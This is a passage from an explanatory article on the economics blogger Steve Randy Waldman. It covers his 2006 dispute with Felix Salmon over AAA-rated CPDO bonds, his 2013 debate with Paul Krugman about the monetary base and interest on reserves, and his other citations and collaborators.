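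Starkman also cited reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that supported the harsher view. Borrowers whom the bank turned down after the trial owed everything they had saved during it, often at once. Someone whose payment had dropped from $1,500 a month to $1,000 for six months would owe $3,000, and the trial would also have damaged her credit record.

Starkman also wrote that there was no evidence the bloggers had influenced HAMP. The Treasury considered the matter closed. When Konczal suggested using the programme's unspent money to stimulate the economy, officials told him that at least $40 billion of the $50 billion was already committed. Waldman proposed a guaranteed income for two years, paid equally to every adult citizen, and an official answered that it would not pass Congress. An official also said that he could not see how limits on the size of banks would help and had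 rejected them. By then Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law, and Waldman complained that the Treasury and congressional leaders had dismissed the structural approach he favoured. He had enjoyed the afternoon, which reminded him of a lively university seminar, but he expected it to have no more effect than a seminar would.

Officials may still have picked up ideas from blogs without saying so. A Treasury spokesman, Andrew Williams, told the *New York Times* in 2009 that Geithner had asked for a daily collection of relevant blog posts when he ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It is not known whether the collection ever included anything from Interfluidity.

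## Which economists and bloggers argued with Waldman, and about what?

Two of Waldman's arguments with other writers ended more clearly than his arguments with the Treasury. Felix Salmon, a finance blogger, disagreed with him about a new kind of bond in 2006 and later admitted he had been wrong. Paul Krugman, the economist and *New York Times* columnist, argued with him about money in January 2013 and found that he mostly agreed with Waldman.

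### Felix Salmon and the CPDO

The bond was the constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO, which the bank ABN Amro introduced in 2006. Standard & Poor's rated it AAA, the grade for the safest debt, yet it paid about 2 percentage points more than ordinary AAA debt.

Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, explain how it worked. The issuer held the investors' money in cash, as security for selling insurance against default by a large group of sound companies. For every $100 of cash, the issuer could insure up to $1,500 of debt. If the premium was 0.3 per cent a year, it earned $4.50 on top of the interest on the cash, and it had promised investors only about $2 of that. When it fell behind, it insured more debt, up to the limit, to win back its losses. If it got far enough ahead to cover every remaining payment, it stopped selling insurance and held cash. If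 it lost about nine-tenths of the money, it closed and returned what was left.

On 13 November 2006 Waldman pointed out that if the rating was right, the CPDO broke a basic rule of finance, that nobody can make a riskless profit out of nothing. Suppose ordinary AAA bonds pay 5 per cent and CPDOs pay 7. A trader borrows $100 million of the ordinary bonds, sells them and buys CPDOs with the proceeds. Each year he collects $7 million and passes $5 million to the bonds' owner. After ten years the CPDOs repay $100 million, and he uses it to replace the borrowed bonds. He has made $20 million without using any money of his own, and if the two investments are equally safe, he has taken no risk.

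Waldman did not believe in free money, so he concluded that the extra 2 points paid for a risk the rating left out, that the rating agencies' models were wrong. A CPDO worked like a gambling strategy of raising the bet after each loss. This can work very well, but its success depends on the odds of a long losing streak. The agencies had estimated those odds from the recent past, although nobody could calculate the chance that credit markets would change.

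Salmon had a good answer to the arbitrage argument, and Waldman quoted it at length the next day in *Shootout at the CPDO corral!* CPDOs were harder to sell than government bonds, so they ought to pay more even if they were no likelier to default. The trade was also risky. If the CPDOs fell to $90 million while the borrowed bonds rose to $102 million, the trader would be down $12 million on paper, or six years' income from the trade, and might have to close it before it paid off. He would also have to pay to borrow the bonds, and if that cost $1.5 million a year, he would keep only $500,000 a year.

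Salmon also had reasons to trust the rating. The issuer replaced its list of insured companies every six months and dropped any that had weakened, so a default could hurt the CPDO only if a company collapsed very quickly. When credit markets worsened, the CPDO lost value, but the premiums on new insurance rose and helped it recover. Salmon thought the agencies had tried hard to find every way the model could fail, and he told readers who were still uncomfortable that nobody was forcing them to buy.

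Waldman replied that taxpayers had no such choice. International rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated debt, so a bank could buy CPDOs to take more risk while looking safe, and taxpayers would cover its depositors if the bank failed. He didn't think the agencies were stupid, because they earned fees for rating a popular new product and, if it failed in a general crisis, could say that nobody had seen the crisis coming.

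In a December Interfluidity post, *CPDO Zombie Awakens, Is Grumpy*, Waldman accepted Salmon's point about illiquidity and paper losses, but said that an investor who could wait ten years should still make the trade if the rating was right. This is true only if the extra yield more than compensates for the wait, so the arbitrage argument gave reason to suspect the rating but couldn't prove it wrong. Waldman's point about the models was stronger. He told a commenter that Salmon was fun to spar with and that he wanted the links because his blog had little traffic.

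The first CPDO failed within a year. It was a small one arranged by UBS that insured only financial companies. Its investors lost about 90 per cent, according to a Moody's statement quoted in Calculated Risk's *ubs cpdo blows up* (2007). Moody's had given the CPDO its top rating eight months earlier. Gordy and Willemann note that its modelled chance of defaulting within a year had to be below 1 in 250,000 to earn that rating.

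The more diversified CPDOs lasted longer. Gordy and Willemann calculated that a close copy of ABN Amro's first one would have been worth 107.5 per cent of its original value in June 2007, 14 per cent in March 2008 and 83 per cent that May, and would have reached the point of closure on 20 November 2008. Most real CPDOs seem to have been wound up at a heavy loss before then.

Salmon had already conceded in *How to Break a CPDO*, probably in September 2007. "So was I wrong about CPDOs? In a word, yes," he wrote. He had expected a bad downgrade to leave them with a single-A rating, but now junk looked possible. The problem was that the list of companies behind them changed every six months, which had seemed to protect them. Private-equity buyers had loaded several firms with debt, and those firms had dropped off the list. The safer replacements carried lower premiums, so the CPDOs took losses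 on the old list without earning more on the new one. Salmon said he would still buy one at a distressed price.

Waldman was right about the rating but not about everything. He had listed several ways a CPDO could fail, and what happened most resembled the first, a series of jumps in the cost of default insurance. He was also sure that if CPDOs became popular enough, other traders would deliberately make them fail, but Gordy and Willemann doubt that the market ever grew large enough for trading against CPDOs to matter much. And he probably conceded too much when he granted that CPDOs could survive most of what had happened in the previous twenty years. Insurance costs in late 2007, which were very unlikely according to the models, were comparable to those in 2002.

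He may also have overestimated how well buyers understood CPDOs. He thought that banks understood the risk and wanted to hide it from regulators, but some buyers were Australian town councils. Greenacre and O’Connor report in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency* that thirteen councils in New South Wales bought CPDOs that fell to less than a tenth of their purchase price. The councils lost more than A$16 million, according to Bright Law's *Standard & Poor’s liable for ratings misrepresentations*. In November 2012 a judge ruled that the AAA rating had been misleading and negligent. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* reports that the appeal court said council officers "could never have asked the right questions" about such investments.

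### Paul Krugman and the monetary base

In January 2013 some commentators wanted the US Treasury to mint a trillion-dollar platinum coin and deposit it at the Federal Reserve, so that the government could keep spending without borrowing more. Krugman had written that printing money was harmless while interest rates were near zero but would cause inflation once the economy recovered. In his 13 January post *There’s no such thing as base money anymore*, Waldman disputed the inflation claim, arguing that printing money would never again differ much from issuing short-term debt.

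His argument concerned the monetary base, which consists of currency and the reserves that banks keep at the Fed. Until 2008 reserves earned nothing. If the government paid for $100 billion of spending with new money instead of debt while the Fed wanted interest rates at 4 per cent, banks would end up with $100 billion of reserves that earned nothing. They would try to lend them out, rates would fall below 4 per cent, and the Fed would have to sell bonds to take the money back. If the Fed pays 4 per cent on reserves, however, the banks are content to keep them and rates stay where they are. The government, counting the Treasury and the Fed together, then pays $4 billion a year on the new money, the same as it would have paid on the debt at 4 per cent.

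Krugman objected that in normal times most of the monetary base is currency, which earns no interest and is not the same as debt. He suspected that Waldman had confused the two. Waldman replied in the Interfluidity post *Do we ever rise from the floor?* that they disagreed about what the Fed would do, not about economics. He expected the Fed to keep the "floor system", in which it supplies far more reserves than banks need and pays its target interest rate on them, so that no bank will lend for much less. Krugman expected the Fed to shrink the base and return to its old methods.

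Krugman then asked what would happen to the coin after a recovery. The Treasury could borrow a trillion dollars to redeem it, the Fed could cancel its effect by selling assets or paying interest on reserves, or the Fed could do nothing and let the extra money circulate, mostly as currency, which would be inflationary. In *Yet more on the floor with Paul Krugman*, Waldman agreed that doing nothing would differ from issuing debt, but thought it inconceivable that the Fed would choose this, since it would lose control of interest rates.

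To explain why currency didn't undermine his argument, he imagined an orchard that would turn plastic apples into real ones, or the reverse, whenever anyone asked. Only the real apples are good to eat, but nobody would pay more for them, because anyone could convert a plastic one immediately. Similarly, people with more cash than they want can deposit it, and their bank can turn it into reserves that earn interest. The commenter JKH had pointed out that only banks can hold reserves, while anybody can buy government debt. Another commenter answered that a bank passes on a claim to its reserves nearly every time it buys something. That makes reserves easy to spend, but it doesn't guarantee that a bank will pass the interest on to its depositors.

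Krugman gave his fullest answer in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us* (The New York Times, 17 January 2013). He had decided that he and Waldman were asking different questions, and said he mostly agreed with Waldman on Waldman's. On his own question, he thought that paying interest on reserves did not change the basics of policy. He argued that the Fed would still have great power over spending except when interest rates were near zero, and that a deficit paid for with new money would still differ from one paid for with debt, provided people used the terms carefully. When the government borrows from the Fed, it has truly borrowed if the Fed raises the interest it pays on reserves to prevent inflation, and has printed money if the Fed doesn't. Krugman worried that people who called money and debt the same thing would forget this difference.

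So newly created money still differs from government debt if the Fed lets it earn less than the debt does. If both pay the same, the difference mostly disappears. Waldman accepted this a day or so later in *A confederacy of dorks*, on Interfluidity. He agreed that the Fed kept its power, because it can set the rate on reserves by decree and the Treasury's rates follow. On deficits, he said he and Krugman would agree if Krugman applied the term "liquidity trap" to any period when reserves earned at least the Fed's target rate. The term usually describes conditions in which creating money has little effect. Their remaining differences were over this definition and what they expected the Fed to do.

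The bet was bolder than it may look now. One of Waldman's commenters quoted minutes from April 2011 in which most of the Fed officials who wanted to use interest rates to tighten policy preferred to leave the floor system eventually. Waldman was counting on inertia, and on the freedom the system gave the Fed to buy assets in a crisis without losing control of interest rates, though he disliked that freedom. He won in January 2019, when the Fed announced that it would keep operating with ample reserves.

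They returned to the subject that November. Krugman called it silly to think that banks were leaving reserves idle to earn 0.25 per cent interest, and pointed out that Japan had expanded its monetary base without paying interest and got the same result. Waldman wrote in Interfluidity's *Why (and when) interest-on-reserves matters…* (2013) that he had never met anyone who held that view. He agreed that the 0.25 per cent hardly mattered while Treasury rates were also near zero, but his claim was about what would happen when those rates rose.

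Scott Sumner, an economist who wants central banks to steer total spending, raised a different objection in *Krugman, Kaminska, and Waldman*, a post on The Money Illusion. He doubted that the Fed would stop caring how much banks held in reserves. If it wanted reserves to equal 5 per cent of national income, and the public held another 5 per cent in currency, the monetary base (reserves plus currency) would equal 10 per cent of income. In the long run, each extra dollar in the base would then correspond to ten extra dollars of income, so the quantity of money would still matter. But Sumner agreed that the Fed could control inflation for a fairly long time by changing only the interest it paid on reserves.

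Waldman named twelve other writers who had joined in, including Sumner, Nick Rowe, Stephen Williamson and Izabella Kaminska, and called them all dorks. He also noted that Ashwin Parameswaran had made much the same point on Twitter six days before Waldman's first post.

### Other citations

Some writers simply recommended Waldman's explanations. When the government sued Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment, the economist Arnold Kling, writing on Econlib, quoted Waldman's account of the deal. Kling had suspected that the transaction was beyond his understanding, and said that reading Waldman confirmed it.

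The copy of the Wikipedia article *Steve Randy Waldman* lists more citations, though footnotes seldom show whether the citing writer agreed with him. Krugman cited him on 8 November 2011 in "The Return Of Secular Stagnation", and on 14 December 2013 described Waldman as "going medieval" on the journalist Ezra Klein. *The Economist* cited him in January 2014 in a post called "Purchasing power disparity". By July 2015 the British economist Simon Wren-Lewis had recommended one of his pieces on Twitter, adding, "I wish I could write so passionately and yet remain so clear." Matt Levine cited him in his finance newsletter *Money Stuff* on 11 October 2021, in an item about stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value.

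Waldman's known exchanges from 2026 are much less substantial than his argument with Krugman. On Bluesky, he posted a chart of US house prices rising sharply relative to incomes between 2019 and 2022, and credited another user, Steve Roth, with the point that higher interest rates had also made mortgages more expensive. He copied Roth into a different post.

### Collaborators

Almost all these people argued with Waldman in public or shared his work, and none is known to have written an article with him. Kid Dynamite, who had attended the 2009 Treasury meeting, came closest to being a collaborator in the Krugman exchange. Waldman thanked him for helping, by correspondence, with the first post on base money, and added that Kid Dynamite didn't necessarily agree with any of it.

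Waldman also appeared alone when he gave *an introduction to fiat money* to an Ethereum group in Silicon Valley on 10 March 2016. In one of his first slides, he warned that nothing in the talk was authoritative and that to define money was "to invite controversy". His long interviews with Mortgage Calculator and The Browser were about his own work. Even with Brad Setser, to whom he said he owed so much, he was a reader and commenter on Setser's blog rather than a co-author.
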